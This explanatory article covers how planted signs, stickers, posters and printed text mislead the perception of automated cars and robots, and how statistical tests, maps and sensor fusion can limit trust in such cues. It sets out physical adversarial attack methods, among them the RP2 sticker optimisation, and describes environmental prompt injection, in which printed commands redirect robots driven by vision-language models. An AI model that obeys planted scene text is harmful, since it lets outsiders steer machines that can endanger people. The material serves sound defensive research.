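# How planted visual cues mislead machines that rely on their surroundings, and how to limit the trust placed in such cues

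## How a machine reads a scene and why it believes what it sees

Cars with automated driving functions, drones and mobile robots choose their actions largely from what their cameras and other sensors record. A *cue* is anything in the surroundings that one of these systems reads as information about what to do, such as a stalled truck, a lane line, a stop sign or a word on a wall. Nearly all cues are genuine, but these systems can also be misled by a *planted cue*, which is a sign, object, marking or piece of text that someone has placed or altered to make the system misbehave. Making one can require only a printer and some glue.

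Research on the subject is young. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2022 survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues, collected 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of driving systems. The oldest, from 2017, argued that object detection in cars was no reason to worry about adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a neural network misreads them. Two papers from 2018 demonstrated physical attacks on object detection.

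A car that obeyed only signs it could authenticate would ignore fake signs, but it would also ignore real signs it could not authenticate. Engineers therefore have to limit both *false alarms*, where the system reacts to a cue it should have ignored, and *misses*, where it fails to react to a cue it should have obeyed. Measures that reduce one tend to increase the other. How far can a system resist false cues without becoming slow to act on real ones, or failing to act at all?

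### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) divide a car's work into perception (turning sensor data into a description of the scene), planning and control. They note that each stage relies on the previous stage's output being correct. A camera error as a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph can therefore affect its braking.

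The camera produces a flat image, commonly about 20 times a second, in which the sign is a patch of reddish pixels. The system is designed to treat those pixels as a record of what stands at the roadside. At this point it has not established whether the octagon is painted metal, a paper poster or light from a screen.

A recognition model, a neural network trained on labelled pictures, then searches the image. For each object it finds, it outputs a box around the object, a class label such as "stop sign", and a confidence score. A high score means that the area in the box strongly resembles the things that carried this label in training. The score doesn't measure the chance that the highway department put the sign up, because the model wasn't trained to judge that.

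Glare, distance or a passing van can interrupt detection, so a tracking step links detections from frame to frame and bridges the gaps. Ordinary trackers keep an object for at most about three seconds after the last detection. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that cars on sale can keep a sign in memory far longer. The researchers parked each of four recent models, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, while the fourth had lost it by the 20-second test. The researchers call the design spatial memorization, because the car drops the sign when it passes the sign's position, however long that takes. The design relies on signs staying where they were seen.

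The planner typically works from a list of objects and their positions, not from the picture. A stop sign on the list becomes a line on the road where the car's speed must reach zero. The planner may also use map data, but that data is rarely trusted enough to override the camera. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter in Tesla's Model S owner's manual, describes a feature that relies mainly on camera data, supported by GPS and maps, and warns that even the newest maps lack some lights and signs. A sign's absence from the map is therefore weak evidence that the sign is fake.

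The controller comes last and turns the plan into brake pressure. It compares the car's actual speed with the planned speed, but neither it nor any earlier component checks whether there is a good reason to stop.

Shen and colleagues reported in 2022 that industry overwhelmingly built its systems from separate modules like these, because engineers can debug them and write safety rules into them more easily. They also reported that single networks running from image to steering were used only for demonstrations. A single network removes the hand-overs between modules, but its input is still a picture of a sign, and that picture carries no proof of origin.

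In many cars a human driver can correct the machine's mistakes, but a driverless taxi has no one in the driver's seat to do so. *Driver assistance* means functions that warn, brake or steer while a human driver remains responsible. The Tesla feature slows for every traffic light it detects, including green ones, and in most cases the driver has to press the accelerator before the car will continue. According to the manual, the car may detect a light or sign wrongly and slow down unexpectedly, or it may ignore an intersection that a tree or a large vehicle hides from the camera.

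### Facts and messages

A stalled truck in the lane is a physical fact that several sensors can measure. The camera records its outline. A *lidar*, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, gives its shape and range, and a radar uses radio echoes to give its range and relative speed. *Sensor fusion* combines such measurements into one estimate of the scene. It also makes possible a *cross-check*, which tests one cue against evidence from another sensor, another moment, a map or a verified sender. Physical facts can still be faked. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, describes laser signals that make a lidar register obstacles that aren't there. But a forger has to imitate a truck's effect on every sensor in use, and one more measurement could in principle settle whether the truck is there.

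A stop sign is a solid object too, but the car needs its message, which binds drivers because a body with the power to regulate the road put the sign there. Lidar can confirm that there is a flat plate on a post, but not that such a body put it there. A stolen stop sign on a newly installed post would pass every physical test because it is a real stop sign. Traffic lights, lane lines and printed words are also messages, and nothing in the image proves who put them there, so a better camera would not help.

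The same gap exists in traffic law, which resolves doubt in the sign's favour. Florida's traffic code, as published by the Florida Senate, presumes that an official sign in roughly the proper position is there by lawful authority, unless competent evidence shows otherwise. Texas has a provision titled *Traffic Control Device Presumed to Be Lawful*. A sign's appearance also doesn't show that the state installed it, because Florida requires private bodies to use conforming signs wherever they invite the public (Florida Statutes, *Sale or purchase of traffic control devices by nongovernmental entities; prohibitions*, 2012). The stop sign at the exit of a supermarket car park may therefore be the supermarket's own. The scheme depends on uniformity, for machines as well as people, but uniformity also gives forgers a template to copy. California's sign manual, in Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic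 Control Devices* (2026), lists condition, uniformity and consistent application among the things that affect how well driving automation reads signs.

Designers accept this for good reasons. Road crews put up signs faster than mapmakers can record them, so a car that obeyed only mapped signs would ignore a stop sign put up yesterday at roadworks. The legal presumption also leaves a driver, or a car acting for one, little room to wait for proof, and a missed sign can lead to several deaths.

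A crash in Florida shows the danger of a missing cue, with no automation involved. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, a Camaro carrying three 18-year-olds entered a rural crossing in Hillsborough County without stopping, and a truck with the right of way hit it and killed all three. The stop sign was lying on the ground. Police charged three young people who admitted stealing about twenty other signs in the area but denied touching this one, and in 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter. The convictions did not stand, although people still cite the case as a prank that ended in prison sentences for killing. In *Miller v. State*, Judge Davis (2001) wrote for a Florida appeal court that no direct evidence tied the defendants to the fallen sign, and the court ordered a new trial because the prosecutor's closing argument had misstated key testimony. According to the National Registry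 of Exonerations, the state dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001, after the witness who had dated the thefts to the eve of the crash said he had lied. Another witness had seen a truck backing towards the sign the day before the crash. Nobody has established who or what brought the sign down.

The case does show how completely a driver depends on the sign being there. Someone who knew the crossing might have stopped from memory, but to anyone else the missing sign looked like permission to go. The Los Angeles Times, in *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life* (1997), reported that at least 11 people who testified had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash and had not reported it. It also quoted a county engineer's estimate that 25% of all the signs put up in the Tampa area are lost to vandals, thieves and collisions. That is one official's guess about one area, but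 it suggests that signs often fail without anyone trying to mislead a robot.

The law protects road signs mostly through punishment. Florida Statutes' *Interference with official traffic control devices or railroad signs or signals* (2024) forbids anyone without lawful authority from altering, defacing, knocking down or removing an official sign, and Florida Senate's *Title XXIII* lists a separate section on displaying unauthorized ones. Such rules deter people who expect to be caught, but they give a car at the crossing no information about whether a sign is genuine.

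### The attacker and the attacks

An attacker who plants cues can place or change things in the machine's view but has no access to the vehicle or its software. This attacker can use stickers, posters, painted lines, projected images and roadside screens, but cannot break into the car's computer or put tape on the sensor, which requires touching the vehicle. Laser pulses aimed at a lidar are a borderline case because the attacker can stay outside the car but needs equipment that feeds false signals directly to the sensor, whereas a poster is just an object in the scene.

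Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) uses the standard terms "white-box" for attacks in which the attacker knows the model's inner workings and "black-box" for attacks in which those are hidden. A common black-box method is transfer, where the attacker develops a pattern against a model that is open to inspection and hopes that it also works on the closed one. Because carmakers keep their software closed, the 2024 study by Wang and colleagues treats transfer as the most realistic threat to production cars. White-box results are closer to an upper bound on what an attacker on the street could do.

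A *hiding attack* makes a system miss a sign or object that is there. Attackers usually put a patch on the face of a stop sign, which people can still read easily. Removing the sign is a cruder method that also deceives people. An *appearing attack* makes a system detect a sign or object that is not there, for instance with a poster. An altered sign falls between the two because the system detects it but misreads it, as when tape on a speed sign changes the number that the car registers. Yan and Yin would call the attack targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong reading, and untargeted if any wrong reading will do.

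Written commands are a newer kind of planted cue. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text, which can include commands to a machine. Some robots and drones now run on such models. *Environmental prompt injection* is text placed in a scene that the model treats as an instruction instead of as part of the scene. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes experiments in which printed commands redirected such machines without anyone hacking their software. Because a model that reads sentences is not limited to a fixed list of meanings, as a sign recogniser is, an attacker can ask for anything the machine is able to do.

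The harm depends on whether the machine misses something real or detects something that isn't there. Shen and colleagues sort the aims of attacks on driving systems into safety hazards, traffic violations and loss of mobility. Missing a stop sign can lead to a violation or a collision. Detecting a sign or obstacle that doesn't exist can make a car brake suddenly or leave it stuck in the road.

### Fooling a frame and fooling a car

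*Model-level success* is the share of single camera frames in which an attack fools the recognition model. *System-level success* is the share of encounters in which the whole vehicle or robot shows or does the wrong thing. Most published success rates are model-level, and the two can differ greatly. *From bits to atoms* argues that what matters is whether perception errors lead to unsafe plans and actions.

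Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured the difference. They printed stop signs carrying published hiding attacks and filmed them outdoors from the path a car would take. They used the footage to measure how often four recognition models still detected each sign at each distance, then fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller, with ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The most effective attack fooled its model in 71.2% of frames, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign under any attack.

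The explanation is that the attacks failed while the car still had room to stop. One of them hid the sign from its model in 53.1% of frames overall, but between 15 and 20 metres the model still detected the sign 90.4% of the time. Braking from 30 mph takes about 15 metres, so the tracker was already following the sign before the car needed to brake. These results may understate the risk, because the simulator dropped detections at random, which is probably easier for a tracker to handle than one long gap. When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

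Memory protects a car against hiding attacks but helps appearing attacks succeed. Suppose an attack always works in one half of the approach and never works in the other, so its model-level success is 50%. In a car with spatial memorization, a hiding attack like this fails every time, because the car detects the sign in the half where the attack does nothing and then remembers it. An appearing attack succeeds every time, because the half where it works is enough to put the false sign into memory.

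The 2024 study turns this into a formula. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let the attack succeed in any one stretch with probability *x*. A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them, and an appearing attack in at least one:

hiding: *x*^*m*  appearing: 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

With *x* at 50% and five stretches, hiding succeeds in 3.1% of encounters and appearing in 96.9%. This calculation treats the stretches as independent, which they hardly are. A poster that fools the camera at 20 metres will often fool it at 15 metres too, which narrows the gap between the two rates. Success in this study also means only that the car displays the wrong thing, whether or not it brakes in response. Still, the direction of the effect seems solid, because a memory that retains a real sign while a passing van blocks it will also retain a false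 one.

An obvious remedy is to make the system look longer before it memorises anything. The *confirmation delay* is the time a system waits for more evidence before it acts on a cue. In the formula, a longer delay means fewer stretches and so fewer chances for a false sign to enter memory. Over a 30-metre approach at 30 mph, a car that memorises a sign from a single frame has about 45 stretches, and a false sign with a 5% chance of being accepted in each would get through about 90% of the time. A one-second delay leaves just over two stretches and lowers that figure to about 11%. The true difference must be smaller, because neighbouring frames look much alike. Waiting also uses up road, since in one second at 30 mph the car travels more than 13 metres, nearly the distance it needs to stop.

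## What theory says about telling real cues from planted ones

Whether a longer confirmation delay justifies the extra road it uses depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how much the car can learn by looking for another second. Statisticians have studied decisions of this form since the 1940s, mostly for factories and signal processing, and many of their results apply to a car approaching a sign. But their proofs rest on assumptions that hold only loosely in ordinary traffic and that an attacker can deliberately violate.

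### When to obey a doubtful sign

Suppose the camera has detected a stop sign and the car must either obey it or ignore it. Let *E* stand for all the evidence the car has. Obeying is a mistake if someone planted the sign, so the expected cost of obeying is the probability of a planted sign, given *E*, times the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of ignoring the sign is the probability that it is genuine, given *E*, times the cost of a miss. The car should obey when ignoring would cost more:

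P(genuine | *E*) × cost of a miss > P(planted | *E*) × cost of a false alarm

Under this rule, the car should obey a sign when the odds that it is genuine exceed the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss. If a miss does five times as much harm as a false alarm, the car should obey when the odds exceed 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%. It will therefore obey some signs that are probably fake. Obeying them still does less harm on average than ignoring them, but an attacker can exploit this policy.

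New evidence changes the odds through the *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the sign is genuine, divided by the probability of seeing it if the sign is planted:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises trust in the sign, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, among all tests with the same rate of one kind of error, a test that compares this ratio with a threshold has the lowest rate of the other kind. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses this classical theorem as a starting point.

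Suppose the attacker copies a sign perfectly, down to the paint and metal. The camera is as likely to record a given image from the copy as from a genuine sign, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the image doesn't change the odds that the sign is genuine. Further frames don't change the odds either, because each also has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Statisticians measure how far two sources of data differ with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation. Xie and colleagues note that it is zero only when the two sources produce identically distributed data, as a real cue and a perfect copy would. Planted posters are rarely perfect copies, and a system could learn to recognise glossy paper or a wrong border, but an attacker can correct such faults by spending more on the copy, so evidence stays useful only if the attacker does not control it.

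### A map check with invented numbers

A map may provide such evidence, since a person with a poster usually can't edit it. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the map lists 90% of genuine signs and 2% of planted ones. A planted sign might be listed because a survey vehicle recorded it as real, or because the forger happened to choose a spot where a genuine sign used to stand. If the map lists the sign, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.98, or about 0.1. A miss is again five times as bad as a false alarm, so the car obeys when the odds that the sign is genuine are above 0.2 to 1.

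| Where the camera detects the sign | Odds of genuine to planted before the check | Map lists the sign | Map does not list it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 999 to 1 | about 45,000 to 1: obey | about 102 to 1: obey |
| Odd spot between junctions | 1 to 1 | 45 to 1: obey | about 0.1 to 1: ignore |
| Motorway | 0.02 to 1 | 0.9 to 1: obey | about 0.002 to 1: ignore |

At the ordinary junction the check makes no difference. Fakes are so rare there that even an unlisted sign is almost certainly genuine, so the car will also obey a good copy planted at a plausible junction. The check can stop the car from obeying a sign only where the starting odds that the sign is genuine lie between 0.2 and about 2 to 1 (a probability between 17% and 66%). On the motorway the check has the opposite effect, as a map entry makes the car obey a sign that it would otherwise have ignored.

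The same check lowers trust in genuine temporary signs that the map doesn't list yet. The car divides the odds that such a sign is genuine by about ten, just as it would for a fake. If the sign also stands in an odd spot, as signs at roadworks often do, the car ignores it, which is a miss.

The error comes from applying a ratio meant for permanent signs. If the map lists only 5% of genuine temporary signs, the correct ratio for an unlisted one is 0.95 / 0.98, or 0.97, so its absence from the map is almost no evidence that it was planted. A car could use that ratio whenever it detects cones and barriers, but an attacker could then disable the map's protection by putting out a few cones.

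The rule also assumes that the designer knows these probabilities and that they stay constant. The 2% figure describes forgers who choose their spots without looking at a map. A forger who looks for places where the city has removed a stop sign and the map is out of date could push that figure towards 100%, which would lower the ratio from 45 to about 0.9. The starting odds can also change because they depend on how often people plant signs at a given kind of place.

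Multiplying the ratios from several checks requires the checks to be independent as well. A map built from other cars' cameras may list a poster because those cars passed it too. In that case, the map adds nothing to what the car's own camera has already recorded.

### What waiting costs

At 50 km/h each second of confirmation delay uses up 13.9 metres of road. The longest delay the car can afford is:

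(detection distance − braking distance) / speed

Suppose a car's camera detects stop signs at 60 metres. From 50 km/h, moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 32 metres, which leaves 28 metres, or two seconds, for further checks. From 100 km/h, the same braking takes 129 metres, more than twice the detection distance. Even hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes 55 metres from that speed, which leaves less than 0.2 seconds. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, a faster car has less time to check whether a sign is real, even though a wrong decision does more damage at higher speed.

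Within the time available, the car needs a rule for when to stop looking. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. After each observation, the tester adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. If the total rises above an upper threshold, the tester accepts one hypothesis, and if it falls below a lower threshold, the tester accepts the other. If the total is between the thresholds, the tester takes another observation.

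*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of work on such tests, credits Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz with proving in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as the rule's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof requires observations that are independent and follow the same distribution throughout.

If the planted cue is a perfect copy of a real one, every likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the running total never moves and the test never ends. The car reaches the junction without an answer and has to decide from the starting odds and the seriousness of each possible error, which it could have done 60 metres earlier.

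In another version of the problem that Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe, the total loss is the penalty for a wrong decision plus a fixed penalty for every observation. For a car, the penalty for an extra frame varies, from almost zero while the sign is distant to large once the car reaches the point where it must brake. A car can also slow gently while it keeps looking, instead of only obeying or ignoring the sign. Slowing gently reduces the harm from a false alarm and the distance the car travels during each further second of checking.

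### How delay grows as false alarms become rarer

Wald's test applies to a sign already in view. For most of a drive, though, there is no stop sign, and the system has to notice quickly when one appears without reacting to reflections and noise. Statisticians call this problem *quickest detection*. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to quality control in factories. Walter Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm as soon as a single measurement fell outside set limits. It ignored earlier measurements, so it could be slow to reveal a small fault. E. S. Page instead proposed accumulating evidence across measurements, in a procedure now known as CUSUM, for "cumulative sum".

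For a car, let *ℓ* be the logarithm of a frame's likelihood ratio, this time comparing "a sign is there" with "no sign is there". CUSUM updates a total *W* after every frame *n*:

*W*(*n*) = max(0, *W*(*n* − 1) + *ℓ*(*n*))

While there is no sign, *ℓ* is negative on average, so *W* stays close to zero, its minimum. Once a sign appears, *ℓ* is positive on average and *W* climbs. The system reacts when *W* reaches a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

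Xie and colleagues illustrate the choice of threshold with simulated data in which, at sample 500, the average of a noisy measurement shifts by a tenth of the measurement's standard deviation. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 samples after the shift. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at sample 112, long before the shift.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated the choice as a problem of optimal stopping. His criterion takes the procedures that keep false alarms at least a given time apart on average, and asks which of them has the shortest delay in the worst case. He showed that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the ideal when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by this criterion. For rare false alarms the delay follows a short formula:

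average delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / *D*

Both times are in frames, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between frames with a sign and frames without one. Because the delay grows only logarithmically, designers can make false alarms much rarer without adding much delay. In an invented system with 20 frames per second and a *D* of 0.5, allowing one false alarm per hour gives a delay of about 1.1 seconds, or just under 16 metres at 50 km/h. Allowing only one per thousand hours raises the delay to about 1.8 seconds, or 25 metres, which is less than ten metres more.

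But the delay is inversely proportional to *D*. If *D* fell to 0.05, as might happen in fog, the stricter setting would need 18 seconds and about 250 metres. Getting better evidence from each frame shortens that distance far more than lowering the threshold does.

Driving violates several of the formula's assumptions. One is that frames are independent, which neighbouring frames are not. If every ten frames held only as much information as one, the delay at one false alarm per hour would rise from 1.1 to about 9 seconds. Researchers have extended the theory to dependent data, but that can't supply information the extra frames lack.

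The designer must also know what the data look like with and without a sign. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) covers the case where the designer knows only a range of possibilities, and predicts that a test built for the whole range will perform worse than one built for the true distributions. An attacker makes this harder by choosing the data. A hiding attack in effect makes frames with a sign resemble frames without one, which shrinks *D* and lengthens the delay.

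Finally, the classical theory assumes that the change lasts, so a late detection is worse than an early one but still useful. A car, however, passes a sign within seconds. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the usual criteria may be inappropriate when a detection outside a short window counts as a miss, and looks for procedures that detect the change reliably within that window. This approach fits the stop sign better, because a detector with an excellent average delay could still detect one sign in fifty only after the car has passed the junction.

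Even where its assumptions hold, quickest detection only determines whether a sign is present. It filters out glare, glitches and images that appear for a fraction of a second. A poster glued to a post gives the same steady signal as a real sign, so it passes at any threshold.

### How many sensors it takes to outvote a false one

If checking a cue over time can't expose a fake, comparing it with other sensors might. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many sensors a system needs. In its model, a machine's state, such as its position and speed, changes according to known linear equations, and *p* sensors measure it over time. An attacker adds errors of any size to some of the sensors. The system has no information about which sensors these are or what the errors are. The paper proves that the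 system can recover the true state only if fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted, so it needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to tolerate *f* corrupted ones.

For example, suppose four sensors measure the distance to a truck, and two give 40 metres while the other two give 12. Either pair could be corrupt, and both possibilities produce the same four readings, so no algorithm can tell which distance is right. A fifth, uncorrupted sensor would give the true distance a majority. Detecting a conflict takes fewer sensors than resolving it. If at most *f* sensors are corrupt, *f* + 1 are enough, because at least one will be sound and will disagree with any false measurements.

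The sensors don't all have to measure the same quantity directly, as long as the equations of motion relate their readings. For example, speed readings can expose a position reading that jumps. Taking more rounds of measurements can raise the number of corrupted sensors the system can tolerate, but only until it has taken as many rounds as its state has variables.

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, developed a method for combining sensors that may fail. Each of *n* sensors gives an interval that should contain the true value. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) defines the fused result as the smallest interval that covers every overlap among *n* − *f* of these intervals. The fused interval contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are faulty.

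Suppose a camera places a truck between 38 and 44 metres away, a radar between 40 and 42, and a lidar that is receiving fake pulses between 11 and 12. With *f* set to 1, the method looks for overlaps between pairs. Only the camera and the radar overlap, so it returns 40 to 42 metres. Without the radar, the method would have to cover both remaining intervals and would return 11 to 44 metres, which includes the true distance but is too wide a range for deciding when to brake.

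Guaranteeing a usefully accurate result can require more than a bare majority of sensors to work correctly. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) compared fusion methods in a simulation with ten sensors, of which one to seven were faulty. Marzullo's algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty. Earlier studies had proved worst-case guarantees for the algorithm up to the same limit.

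The basic model of Fawzi and colleagues has no measurement noise, and the attacker corrupts the same sensors throughout. Real sensors are noisy, and an attacker by the road may affect different sensors at different times. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) drops both assumptions for cars that follow one another in a platoon. Its method still requires several on-board sensors to measure the same variable, and fewer than half of them can be compromised.

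That last requirement is the hardest to meet on the road, because the bound is on the number of corrupted sensors, and one object might corrupt several. If a camera, a radar or a lidar gives a false measurement of a truck, the other two sensors can outvote it, but a full-size dummy truck with a metal skin could affect all three.

The bound helps even less with the face of a sign, which only cameras can read. A designer could fit five cameras, enough under the formula to tolerate two corrupted ones, but the same poster would appear in all five. Each would correctly record an octagon with the word STOP on it, so none would be corrupted in the theorem's sense. Extra cameras do protect against a dazzled lens or a pattern that works from only one angle.

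A map or a message from a verified sender is evidence about whether the sign is official. But if the car has only a camera and a map, it can detect a conflict between them but can't settle it by majority vote. It then has to fall back on the odds that the sign is official and the harm that each possible mistake would cause.

### When a model learns to ignore too much

Stickers on a genuine sign pose a different problem from a perfect copy, because the sign's true meaning is still visible. A common defence is *adversarial training*, in which engineers alter training images slightly and teach the model to give the same answer as before. They often measure the size of an alteration by the largest change in the brightness of any single pixel. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this defence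 can make a model keep its answer even when an alteration changes the correct one.

Pixel-based measures of change match human perception poorly. A faint pattern over a whole picture can count as a bigger change than a short stroke that turns a 3 into an 8. If engineers train a model to ignore only changes smaller than the smallest one that would alter an image's meaning for people, larger but meaningless changes can still fool it. If they train it to ignore larger changes as well, it will also ignore the one that altered the meaning.

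A measure that always ranked changes by their meaning would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An algorithm altered 100 digits, and one of them altered 50 by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit without changing any pixel by more than 40% of the brightness range. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. Most agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

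The researchers gave the same images to a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the original test digits, no change within the 40% limit could alter its answer. The guarantee held, but this led to errors when a change made people see a different digit and the model kept its original answer. The model agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

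One test used automatically generated examples in which changes limited to 30% had altered the meaning for people. An ordinary, undefended model agreed with the human labels 33% of the time, while a model adversarially trained against changes of exactly that size never did. Models that had learned to ignore only very small changes also did worse than the undefended one, so the effect does not depend on extreme settings.

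MNIST digits are centred, clean and nearly black and white, so they represent road scenes poorly. Tramèr and colleagues chose them because no other vision task at the time had models with strong resistance of this kind. They took no measurements on natural photographs, but they give some examples and argue that in any collection of images with small objects, a small change is enough to cover an object and so alter what the picture shows.

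A distant sign looks small in an image, so speed limits of 30 and 80 may differ by only a few pixels. A model trained to ignore a sticker of that size could plausibly ignore the digit too, although the MNIST results can't show how often this would happen.

As a partial remedy, the researchers also trained models on digits that they had rotated and shifted in addition to changing the pixels. This teaches a model more directly which differences are irrelevant. These models agreed with people more often than other adversarially trained models did, but those trained to withstand large pixel changes still did worse than a model with no defence.

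## Laboratory experiments on models that recognise signs

The altered digits in that experiment were image files, so each pixel reached the model as the researchers had set it. A pattern on a stop sign sticker is printed, lit by changing daylight and captured through a lens, and its size and angle in the image change as the car approaches. Any of these factors can spoil a pattern that works in a file. Since 2017, researchers have tried to make patterns that still work on real signs and have measured how often they do.

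### One pattern for many views

The usual method tunes a pattern on many views of the sign at once. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, search for the pattern *δ* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + *P*(*δ*) + average over views *i* of *J*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *T*ᵢ(*M*·*δ*)), *y*)

Here *x*ᵢ is one picture of the sign, taken at a particular distance, angle and brightness. The mask *M* limits the pattern to chosen parts of the sign, since an attacker can't change the background, and *T*ᵢ shrinks and turns the pattern to match the sign in picture *i*. The model *f* then labels the altered picture. *J* measures how far the model's output is from *y*, the wrong label the attacker wants, so a low *J* means the attack works in that view. The term ‖*M*·*δ*‖ is the size of the change to the sign, and *λ* sets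 how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it small. *P* is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce.

Averaging makes the pattern robust. In an invented example with five distances, pattern A has a *J* of 0.1 at one distance and 3 at the other four, while pattern B has 0.8 at all five. A is better at that one distance, but B has the lower average *J* (0.8 against 2.42), so the search selects B.

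The search uses the change in *J* caused by a small change in each pixel, and calculating this normally requires white-box access to the model or to a similar one. The average also counts every view equally, so a pattern can score well overall and still fail at the distance where a car has to start braking.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues called their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2, and tested it on two networks they had built. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, plus the American stop sign, with 95.7% accuracy. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away.

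Stickers that looked like abstract art caused the first network to label the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 positions. A similar set, tuned to the second network, caused it to label the sign as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of 15. Stickers that imitated written graffiti worked in 10 of 15. Some of the successes were narrow. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, the first network gave the speed limit a confidence of 37% and the stop sign 31%.

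For the field test, the researchers fixed a smartphone to a car and began recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, driving at up to 20 mph. In every tenth frame, which they ran through the networks, the abstract stickers produced the speed limit the researchers intended 84.8% of the time on the first network and 87.5% on the second. These rates measure only the networks' outputs and come from very few drives (the second comes from two recordings), and neighbouring frames from one drive are hardly separate trials.

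In both tests the researchers also cropped each image to the sign by hand before the network classified it. A car has to find the sign first, and this detection step became the main subject of a dispute.

### The objection that a car keeps moving

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested how distance affects attacks on YOLO, a widely used detector, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, the oldest paper in the survey by Shen and colleagues. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with each of three methods, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With one of the methods, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that a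 moving car would misread such a sign only from a small range of distances and would otherwise read it correctly.

The evidence was weaker than the paper's title suggested. At 1.5 metres, YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints, which left few detections for the attack to prevent. The three methods also tuned each pattern to a single image, without the averaging that RP2 used. Distance clearly affected the results, but it did not reliably protect the detector. In a parallel test with patterns made to fool a sign classifier, one attack became stronger with distance. YOLO detected 70% as many altered signs as unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, but only 23% as many at 1.5 metres.

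RP2 seemed to answer the objection, because its stickers worked throughout the approach to a sign. The Illinois group replied by running two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own videos. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported that both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. They gave no rates, saying the effect was too strong to need a significance test.

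Their explanation rests on the difference between a classifier and a detector. A classifier receives a picture that is nearly all sign and only has to name it. A detector searches a whole street scene and draws its own box around the sign, usually a little off-centre, so the pattern's position in the box varies slightly each time. It can also use the sign's surroundings. Cropping by hand removes this variation in position, along with much of the effect of distance and angle.

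The RP2 team later tested part of this explanation by cropping the pictures inexactly. The first network then gave the intended wrong label in 70% of cases and a wrong label of any kind in 90%. For the second network, the figures were 60% and 100%. Inexact cropping therefore made it harder to control which wrong label appeared, but the networks still misread the signs in most cases. The test used classifiers, however, so it did not overturn the detectors' success on the same signs.

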